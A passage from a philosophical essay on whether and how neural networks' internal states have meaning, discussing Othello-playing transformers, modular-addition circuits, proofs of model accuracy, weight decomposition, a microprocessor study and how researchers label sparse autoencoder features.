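The obvious reply is that "smaller than" is a real relation, while ours is a list we made up. Shea also requires that the system's own processing respond to the relation among its states, and that the matching relation in the world be relevant to what the system does. In rats, cells that respond to nearby places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to plan a route. The links match distances on the ground, and that match explains why the rat gets to its food. Our made-up relation between things like spoons and Portugal fails Shea's second requirement, because nothing the rat does depends on it.

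This answers Newman's objection, but only by bringing back use and function, so content no longer comes from structure alone. Some ambiguity also remains when the structure is symmetrical. In the earlier example with vectors for "dog", "puppy", "cat" and "kitten", swapping the dogs with the cats left every relation unchanged. Likewise, the states of the modular-addition network stand for numbers only up to a relabelling.

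However, once something else fixes the meaning of a few vectors, structure can determine the meaning of many others. Swapping dogs and cats is the only exchange that preserves all the linear relations among those four vectors, so if anything determines that one of them is about dogs, the contents of the other three follow. A language model's vectors stand in far more relations than those four do, so it's plausible that fixing a few meanings would determine many more, but those few would still have to be fixed from outside the structure.

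### Content as the explainer's gloss

Egan thinks that philosophers have been looking for the wrong thing. She holds that content is only a gloss on a computational theory, meant to connect the theory with the ability scientists wanted to explain. The best gloss depends partly on what they want to explain. The frog's state can then be about flies in a paper on ecology and about small dark spots in a paper on the retina, and both papers can be right.

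A critic will ask why the gloss is so useful if it isn't part of the theory. We explain why the frog gets fed by pointing out that its visual state correlates with flies, and that correlation is a fact about the frog and its surroundings, not about biologists. Egan can accept that the surroundings and the correlation are real. She needs to deny only that these facts single out one of the correlations as *the* content of the state.

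She has to give up the idea that error is a further fact about the mechanism. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system computes the same function as always, and the snap is a mistake only relative to the gloss or to what frogs need. This seems acceptable if we want to explain how the frog's visual system works, but it would be a serious loss for someone who wanted to know whether a language model *believes* what it outputs.

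### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. If a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, the trapped discs change colour. Every move has to trap at least one disc, so you need to know where each colour's discs are to tell which moves are legal.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. It received only tokens for squares, never the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games could hardly explain this, because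 a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made almost no illegal predictions in such games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong in the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong when the network had random weights, so the probe alone can't explain the low error rate. They also changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

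At this point, the network seemed to represent the board in a non-linear way. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). In the later layers, these probes were right on more than 99% of squares. Adding or subtracting the direction for "mine" also changed the network's predictions as if the disc now belonged to the other player, about as reliably as the earlier method.

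The tiny exclusive-or network helps to explain why black and white had been so hard to find:

| Player to move | The disc is | So its colour is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | theirs | black |

A disc is black if either it is "theirs" or Black is to move, but not both. This is exclusive or, which no linear probe can compute from those two facts. A probe with a hidden layer can, as the tiny network did, so the non-linear probes were probably computing the colours from a linear code for "mine" and "theirs".

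Both papers are several years old, and the network was tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard made the result more general by training seven different language models on Othello and finding that they learned similar features of the board. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, made the result more doubtful by showing that much of the original network's computation consisted of many local rules. For example, a neuron might mark a few discs as "theirs" whenever someone had just played a certain square and the squares next to it were occupied.

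Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested Othello networks differently in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by training them further to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the right one. So the networks seem to have kept track of what matters for the next move rather than the full board.

#### Was the content found or chosen?

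Researchers first used linear probes to look for black and white, which is how people describe the board, and the probes failed. Nanda and colleagues grouped the states as "mine" and "theirs" instead, and the same kind of probe worked much better. If the meanings had come only from the researchers, it would be hard to explain why the grouping they tried first did so badly.

By Harding's criteria, the network represents "mine" and "theirs" quite clearly. The probes show that its activations carry the information, and the interventions show that the network uses that information. After an edit, it also predicts moves that would be legal on a board other than the actual one, which is what we would expect from misrepresentation. Selection supports the same conclusion, because correctly representing who owned each disc helped the network predict legal moves.

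However, some of the content came from how the moves were encoded. Reflecting an Othello board across the a1–h8 diagonal swaps d3 with c4, but it leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore rename all the squares this way in the network's inputs, outputs and inner states, and the interpretation would fit as well as before. A state is about d3 rather than c4 only because a particular input token stands for d3. The lists of moves also contain nothing specific to discs, and could equally well record a game played by switching lamps on and off.

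A program generated the 20 million games by keeping track of an imaginary board in its memory and writing down random legal moves, so no one played them. If a state has to be connected with real discs to be about them, the network's states aren't about discs. They might be about the squares of an abstract game, or about the board in the program's memory, which did shape the lists of moves.

Researchers seem to have found the grouping in the network and brought most of its meaning from outside. They discovered that an activation sorts squares into three classes and that the network uses this to predict moves. Whether the classes concern the ownership of discs on an Othello board depends on where the moves came from. Researchers didn't invent this fact about the training data, but nobody could learn it from the weights.

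### The same weights assembled by chance

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact copy of him. The copy would walk and talk as he did. Davidson thought it wouldn't mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them from anyone or encountered what they stand for.

With neural networks, we don't need lightning. The tiny exclusive-or network has nine weights and biases, which are all whole numbers from −2 to 2. If a computer picks each of the nine at random from those five values, it has one chance in 5^9, or about two million, of getting exactly this network. Suppose that it does, and that somewhere else a training run on exclusive or has ended with the same nine numbers. (For a large language model the chance is too small to matter, but the principle is the same.)

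The two networks give the same activations and outputs on every input and respond the same way to every intervention, so every alignment map that works for one works for the other. But on the selection accounts, only the trained network's states have contents. On these accounts, if a hardware fault made both networks output 1 for the input (1, 1), only the trained network's output would be a mistake.

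Some people take this as a refutation of selection accounts, because it seems absurd that two identical machines could differ in this way. Millikan answers that functions in general depend on history. A heart-shaped lump that came together by chance wouldn't have the function of pumping blood, even if it happened to pump some. Shea softens the result by allowing a system to acquire functions once its behaviour starts to help it persist. The example also needs a network that nobody picked for what it does, and that kind of selection is harder to avoid than it seems. If we drew millions of random networks and kept the first one that computed exclusive or, we would have selected it for computing exclusive or.

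The two networks have the same mechanism, whether or not we accept the conclusion about content. A researcher who received them as files couldn't tell which one came from training, and would explain in the same way how h2 cancels the case where both inputs are on. If the selection accounts are right, this explanation can't depend on the states having contents, because it works equally well for the network whose states have none. The training history would explain other things, such as why the trained network exists and which of its outputs are errors.

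The chance network has all the structure of the trained one, so its states have the same contents if structure and role are enough to determine content. It would meet Harding's criteria only after we connected it to inputs that carry information about something and gave it a task.

### Whether text-only models can refer to the world

Harnad thinks a model that has learned only from text can't connect its words with things. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things, including links to the senses and links between words. They argue that only *referential* grounding, which is whatever makes a state about something in the world, matters for meaning. On their view, a state must carry information about the thing and have acquired the function of doing so.

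Text can supply the information. What people write about Paris depends partly on what Paris is like, so a model trained on their writing can have states that carry information about Paris. The function is harder to get. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and a prediction can be correct even when the sentence is false. If the training text says that the moon is made of cheese, training rewards the model for predicting "cheese".

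Companies then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer true answers to false ones, so this stage can favour states that track facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states acquire a function that involves the world. They think this might also happen during the first stage, in limited domains where predicting the text well requires getting the facts right. On their view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to have states with such a function. Having one wouldn't be enough either, because a state could respond to images without having the function of representing what they show.

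One could object that the model's states may have the function of tracking the raters' approval, since raters reward whatever they believe or like, and training favours a falsehood if they share a false belief. But the same is true of a child who learns about Portugal at school, and we don't usually conclude that the child's thoughts are about the teacher. The objection is stronger when raters regularly approve of false answers, for example because they prefer answers that flatter them. In those cases, the selection account implies that the function isn't to track the facts.

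Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may refer because of the words' history. Someone who has only heard the name "Aristotle" can still use it to refer to Aristotle, because the name has come down through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. A language model's training text belongs to the same chains. If they are right, the reference of the model's words comes from a community of speakers, but this doesn't establish what the vectors inside the model are about.

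*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) shows how much language models can get from the way words are arranged. The models could make sense of texts in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The grammar shows that "dwushed" is a past-tense verb and "zawk" a noun, but it can't show that a zawk is a chair, since "He opened a small box" would fit just as well. The rest of a text can narrow this down, because few stories fit all of its sentences at once. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not a poor substitute for it.

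This supports the idea that relations among words can determine a great deal. But the model had already learned English and used it to find English words for the nonsense. Harnad similarly argued that people can decipher ancient scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world. The model has something like the first language. The experiment shows that it can match "zawk" to the word "chair", but Harnad was asking how anyone connects the word "chair" to actual chairs.

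## Explaining a network without saying what its states mean

Some networks only do arithmetic, so Harnad's question about chairs doesn't arise for them. If researchers can explain any network with mathematics alone, it is probably one of these.

### Adding on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. The network has one token for each number from 0 to 112, one attention layer and one layer of 512 ReLU units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

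The network receives only tokens, not numbers. Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network does the following:

1. It places the tokens on a circle. The token for *a* becomes the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* is 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the circle's *frequency*. Each number is *k*/113 of a turn further round than the one before. The network uses several circles with different frequencies.
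2. It adds the two angles with the identities that students learn in trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from the results of step 2 by a weighted sum. The score is 1 for the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns, and it is lower for every other answer.
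4. It adds up the scores from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because a single circle produces near misses. The network's five main frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, three possible answers to 50 + 80 would get these scores:

| Frequency | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
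| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 25 scores almost as well as 17, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to nearly one full turn. Different wrong answers come close on the other circles, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves, showed that the table of token vectors contained only six frequencies in significant amounts, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns the 512 units' activations into scores was almost exactly a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies,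 accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores.

Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives to right answers). When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so what their account leaves out seems to be mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse. They could also see the mechanism forming during training, thousands of passes before the network's answers to new pairs improved.

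### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and argued that some very similar networks use a different one. In step 2, the Clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*. Attention can do this, but ReLU units can't do it directly. Zhong and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed so that it always treated both inputs alike.

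This network also put the tokens on circles, but instead of adding angles, it took the point halfway between the two tokens. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza, because the points lie inside the circle and each answer has its own pair of slices. The method needs absolute values rather than products, and ReLU units can compute absolute values easily.

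The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for an answer therefore has an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is small when the inputs are nearly opposite. Researchers can use this to test which algorithm a network uses, because if the score for the right answer depends strongly on the difference between the inputs, the network uses the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where low values mean strong dependence. Their network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and an ordinary one scored 0.85.

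Later work disputed this division. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both kinds of network follow one abstract algorithm, in which each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate on which the groups agree. They compared the two kinds of network to two programs that run the same search procedure, one written with a list and the other with a queue. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found that the inputs to its ReLU units have the Pizza's shape. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

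*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the test from Zhong and colleagues to networks that add modulo 31, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the Clock side. It also warns that how well a formula fits the outputs can't settle the question alone, because the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza outputs and the reverse is also true. These results may be compatible with those of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found that when a network receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together, its scores hardly depend on the difference between the inputs. They don't count such a network as a Clock either.

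The two sides disagree partly about how much detail an algorithm should include, which causal abstraction also doesn't settle, and partly about facts such as whether a score varies with *a* − *b*. Neither side appeals to what a token or an activation is about, and it's hard to see how doing so would help.

### 112 ways to number the tokens

Suppose someone erases the numbers that Nanda and colleagues assigned to their tokens. We can still run the network on every pair of tokens and record in a table which token it outputs. Is this table enough to recover the numbers?

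We can identify 0 because it's the only token that leaves every other token unchanged when we add it. But we can't tell which token is 1. We can pick any of the other 112 and call it 1. Adding it to itself gives the token we have to call 2, adding it again gives 3, and so on. Because 113 is prime, we reach every token before we get back to 0. Each choice gives a complete and correct addition table, so there are 112 ways to number the tokens.

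In terms of the original numbers, changing from one numbering to another means multiplying every number by the same *k*, where *k* isn't 0. The table survives because *ka* + *kb* = *k*(*a* + *b*). The frequencies don't survive:

| | Original numbers | Doubled | Multiplied by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three tokens | 50 + 80 = 17 | 100 + 47 = 34 | 22 + 103 = 12 |
| First circle | 14 | 7 | 1 |
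| Second circle | 35 | 39 | 54 |
| Third circle | 41 | 36 | 11 |
| Fourth circle | 42 | 21 | 3 |
| Fifth circle | 52 | 26 | 36 |

Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* give the same waves, so the table lists the smaller one. Only the names differ between columns; the weights, the activations and each token's position on each circle stay the same. The claim that the network uses frequency 14 therefore depends on the numbering as well as the network. The fourth circle's frequency is three times the first circle's in every column, so that relation is a fact about the network alone.

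McCracken and colleagues, for example, use this freedom to renumber the inputs so that whichever unit they are studying has frequency 1, which makes units with different frequencies easy to compare.

Choosing the simplest frequencies does not single out a numbering, because any of the five circles can have frequency 1, and another training run would produce other circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with enough units can add modulo an odd prime using any prescribed non-zero frequencies. In the experiments in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), networks learned frequencies spread evenly over all the possible ones.

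The ambiguity is even greater if the outputs can have a different code from the inputs. We can then also add a fixed number *s* to every input, as long as we add 2*s* to every output, which gives 112 × 113 = 12,656 numberings. Textbooks disagree in much the same way about which number a row of strokes stands for.

Training doesn't settle which numbering is correct either. The program that wrote the training examples used one numbering, but it gave the network only tokens, and a program that used any of the other 111 numberings could have written exactly the same examples. How the network is used could settle the question. For example, if someone connected it to a dial with 113 positions, each token would stand for the position it moved the dial to.

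#### When adding and multiplying are the same

Numbering can even affect which operation the network seems to perform. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies about equally, which made them look different from the adding networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this to the numbering. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and we multiply powers by adding their exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. Nguyen renumbered the tokens by their exponents and repeated the Fourier analysis on a network he had trained to multiply. Four frequencies now stood out, and the number of units tuned to a single frequency rose from none to 496 out of 512.

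This network multiplies modulo 113 if we number its tokens one way, and adds modulo 112 if we number them another way. Both descriptions are correct, as with the gate that was both AND and OR, but the second was more useful for finding the mechanism because the pattern was hard to see in the familiar numbering. Nguyen found the better numbering from the structure of the multiplication table, which anyone could recover by running the network.

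#### What the explanation loses

Ordinary addition, where the total never starts again at 0, has no such symmetry. Among 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, 1 is the only non-zero number that isn't the sum of two other non-zero numbers, so the addition table determines every token's place. But the tokens could still stand for 0, 7, 14 and 21, which add up in the same way, or for amounts of money. (Structural theories of content face the same problem.)

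One mechanism in a large language model may serve several subjects. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same machinery for decimal addition to answer plain sums, "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays. If a run of this machinery is about months, the machinery can't make it so, because it also runs for questions about weekdays.

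We can explain the modular-addition network without choosing among the 112 numberings. The network assigns each token a rotation of several circles, and doing the two inputs' rotations one after the other gives the rotation for the answer. This explains why each pair leads to its answer, and it refers to tokens and activations but not to numbers. We can also identify mistaken outputs, because the training table lists the right token for every pair. We lose only the claim that a certain token means 17. Mathematicians would consider this a minor loss, since they treat all 112 numbered tables as the same structure, the cyclic group of order 113.

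### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A convincing explanation of a network can be wrong, and asking what the states mean is only one way to check it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right about 99.92% of the time.

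Anyone can prove this without understanding how the networks work, by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend much more to larger tokens and then copy whatever they attend to. Raising a token's number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Token order hardly matters. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different tokens and assume the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover.

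| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation isn't entirely faithful to the network. The network's weights also contain small irregularities that have no known purpose. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all push in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues think this is the main obstacle to short proofs about larger networks.

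*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to compare explanations: a better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues used it this way in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, but they could get no useful guarantee from the explanations others had published. The same year, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the idea to Pizza networks. They explained the ReLU layer as estimating the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle.

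The proofs depend on which inputs can occur, how often, and which output is right for each. For the largest-of-four task, specifying these requires an order on the tokens but no meanings. If we numbered the tokens backwards, the same calculation would prove that the network finds the *smallest* of four numbers. The tokens could also stand for heights or exam marks.

Right outputs are harder to specify for a language model. If "right" means "the token that comes next in the text", the specification is still only about tokens, and Gross and colleagues think the method would need only small changes to cover a network's loss. If "right" means "true", we can't state what we want to prove without saying what the sentences mean. The meanings would then be part of the task's specification, though not necessarily part of the explanation of the mechanism.

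### Splitting the weights into parts

With another group of methods, researchers look for a network's parts without first guessing its algorithm. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. These criteria are based on description length. If only three of a thousand components matter on some input, we need to describe only those three to explain what the network does with it.

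To see what such a method can find, suppose a layer computes 3*x* + *y* and *x* + 3*y* from two inputs. We can split its weights into two components in the following two ways.

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 2*x* + 2*y*, 2*x* + 2*y* | *x* − *y*, *y* − *x* |
| Split 2 | 3*x*, *x* | *y*, 3*y* |

Both splits add up to the original layer, and all four components are equally simple, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either split. If the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split is better because we need only one of its components at a time. Its second component gives only zeros on (1, 1), and its first gives only zeros on (1, −1). If the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second split is better for the same reason.

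These methods take as given the network's training inputs and some measure of how much a change in the output matters. They can be applied without knowing what the inputs stand for. The inputs and the measure are information about the network that is neither in its weights nor a meaning, but they fill part of the role that a philosopher might have assigned to meanings.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey made the approach more stable in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible matrices and trains a second network to predict which of them are needed for a given input. Both papers tested their methods mainly on small networks whose parts were known in advance. The methods recovered those parts quite well, but this is weak evidence that a language model has parts of the same kind.

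### Separating structure, functions and human terms

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a general theory of what such methods are doing. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, and distinguish three items:

- The *syntax* is a diagram of a network's parts and the connections between them.
- The *semantics* consists of the functions that the parts compute.
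- The *human terms* are the explanations that people give of the parts.

Their use of "semantics" could be confusing. In the exclusive-or network, the semantics of h2 would be the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which Searle and Harnad would count as syntax. h2 would be *about* something only once the human terms are added, if at all.

Gauderis and colleagues require two ways of explaining part of a network in human terms to give the same result. We can explain the part by its place in the diagram, or first look up the function it computes and then explain that function. In symbols, if *D* assigns functions to parts, *E* assigns explanations to functions and *I* assigns explanations to parts, then *I*(part) = *E*(*D*(part)) for every part. This rules out some bad labels. For example, if two units compute the same function, a researcher can't call one a fraud detector and the other a spelling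 checker just because they are in different layers.

A good explanation also has to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each part's function from it, within some tolerance, and should be as short as possible. Gauderis and colleagues divide its length into the length of the description of the parts and their connections and the length of their interpretation. The description depends only on the network, so a computer can try to shorten it by replacing complicated parts with simpler ones that do the same job overall, for example by splitting the weights. The length of the interpretation depends on the reader. They prove that a simpler decomposition makes the whole explanation shorter only if the description shrinks by at least as much as the interpretation grows. They conjecture that shortening the description usually helps people understand the network.

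The theory takes a network's input-output behaviour as fixed and requires a measure of how different two outputs are, but it doesn't require the inputs and outputs to stand for anything. The agreement condition doesn't give them meanings either. Suppose a set of explanations satisfies it, and we swap the human terms consistently, for example by doubling every number modulo 113, so that "17" becomes "34". Both routes still agree, because we have changed the end of each in the same way, and we can still reconstruct every function by undoing the swap. All 112 numberings of the modular-addition network therefore pass, and so do both "both inputs are on" and "carry digit" as terms for h2. Whether one of them seems shorter or more familiar depends on the reader.

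I think the theory is more useful if we accept this result than if we try to avoid it. It separates the part of an explanation that we can check against the network from the part that helps people follow it. But Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments, and we don't yet know whether anyone can compute these costs for a large network.

### A microprocessor that neuroscientists couldn't explain

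All of these approaches rely on complete access to the network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) find this encouraging because they think the main problem is complexity, not opacity. But complete access has failed to produce understanding before.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record everything. They used the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as examples of the chip's behaviour.

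Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Some of the rest mattered to only one game. The transistors that mattered only to Donkey Kong carry out simple operations that aren't specific to that game, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as the activity of cells in the visual system varies with brightness, but this didn't explain what the transistors were for. A method that summarises the activity of many parts at once detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the chip's known organisation into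 registers that store numbers, a unit for arithmetic and a decoder for instructions.

Someone who thinks that explanation needs meaning could say we should expect this. Engineers understand the chip because they know that certain voltages stand for digits and certain bytes are instructions. Jonas and Kording's methods used only the voltages, which were not enough to explain the chip.

We can test this by imagining two other studies. In the first, the researchers learn what every voltage stands for but keep the same methods. They would still have a list of transistors that matter to all three games, a list of those that matter to none, and many correlations. They would know that a wire carries a binary digit, but not which transistors make up the adder. In the second, they learn nothing about meanings but use better methods. They use the wiring to group transistors into logic gates, then search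 for the pair of exclusive-or and AND gates that adds two binary digits, and for the pattern the same pair shows with high and low voltages swapped. They would then find the adder without knowing which voltage was 1. The decoder's wiring also determines which byte makes the chip add, and the researchers could discover this by feeding in different bytes and watching what happened.

Poor methods therefore seem to explain most of the failure. The study did use some meanings from outside, and they hindered the analysis. "Donkey Kong" is a category that matters to people who play games, and nothing in the chip corresponds to it. Using the ordinary numbers similarly hindered the analysis of the multiplying network.

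The opposing case still has some force, because the researchers in the second study needed to think of looking for an adder, and they would probably do so because they knew that people build chips to calculate. Nanda and colleagues likewise knew that their network had learned modular addition, and could look for mathematics that suited the task. Such knowledge helps someone find an explanation, even if the explanation doesn't use it and anyone can check the explanation without knowing what the states mean. Researchers who study a language model have much less of this knowledge. They know that the model predicts text, but not which of the many tasks involved a given part performs.

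## Describing a network's features in words

Researchers usually don't know in advance what a part of a language model does, so they often start from its activations. They break the activations into features, look at the texts each feature responds to, and describe the feature in a few words, such as "DNA sequences" or "legal terminology". If people bring meanings to a network from outside, they most likely do so when they write these descriptions.

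### How researchers make a label

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

- z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of the matrix W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its number in z (plus a fixed vector b₂). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training makes as small as possible on average:

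loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term grows with the total amount of all features, so training favours sums with few features. The number λ sets the weight of this second term. Some newer versions drop it and keep only the largest numbers in z.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The autoencoders rewrote vectors of 2,304 numbers as sums of roughly 80 to 320 features from a set of 73,728. To label a feature, the researchers collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description. They then gave another instance of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The label's score is the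 share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Step | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Record activations | A collection of texts |
| Train the autoencoder | The number of features and the value of λ |
| Find the passages that activate a feature most | Nothing new |
| Write a description | Concepts, and words for them |
| Score the description | A reader who understands the words |

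Human concepts enter at the fourth step, even if a language model writes the description, because the model learned its concepts from human texts. The first three steps would work equally well on texts in a script that nobody could read.

The score still depends on human concepts, because it measures whether a reader with those concepts can use the description to sort passages. A feature that followed a real pattern for which people have no concept would get a low score.

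The score is also a weak test of whether a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to mentions of Paris, and its label is "European cities". The label fits every passage that activates the feature, and few of the other passages will mention a European city, so it scores close to 1. The problem is worse for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and its label is wrong about a tenth of active passages and a tenth of inactive ones. The label scores 0.9, but on those 10,000 passages it would probably pick out the right one along with about 1,000 wrong ones.

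### Features that change with the size of the set

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, and different numbers give different features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a single-layer language model, Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a code that turns computer files into strings of letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. The feature for encoded text is hard to see as a concept that people imposed, since hardly anyone sorts base64 that way.

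Splitting is a problem because larger sets can combine several concepts in one feature as well as add detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions that a first one had learned. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Einstein into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so a large set doesn't necessarily contain the smallest parts.

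The loss itself can also make a label misleading. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activations for every word that begins with S, and a further (0, 1) for the word "short". The activations for "short" are then (1, 1). An autoencoder with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs one unit of each to rebuild this vector, a total of 2. An autoencoder with the features (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41 units of the second feature. Both rebuild every vector, but the second has the lower loss, so training favours it. (Researchers keep all directions at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the numbers in z by making its directions longer.)

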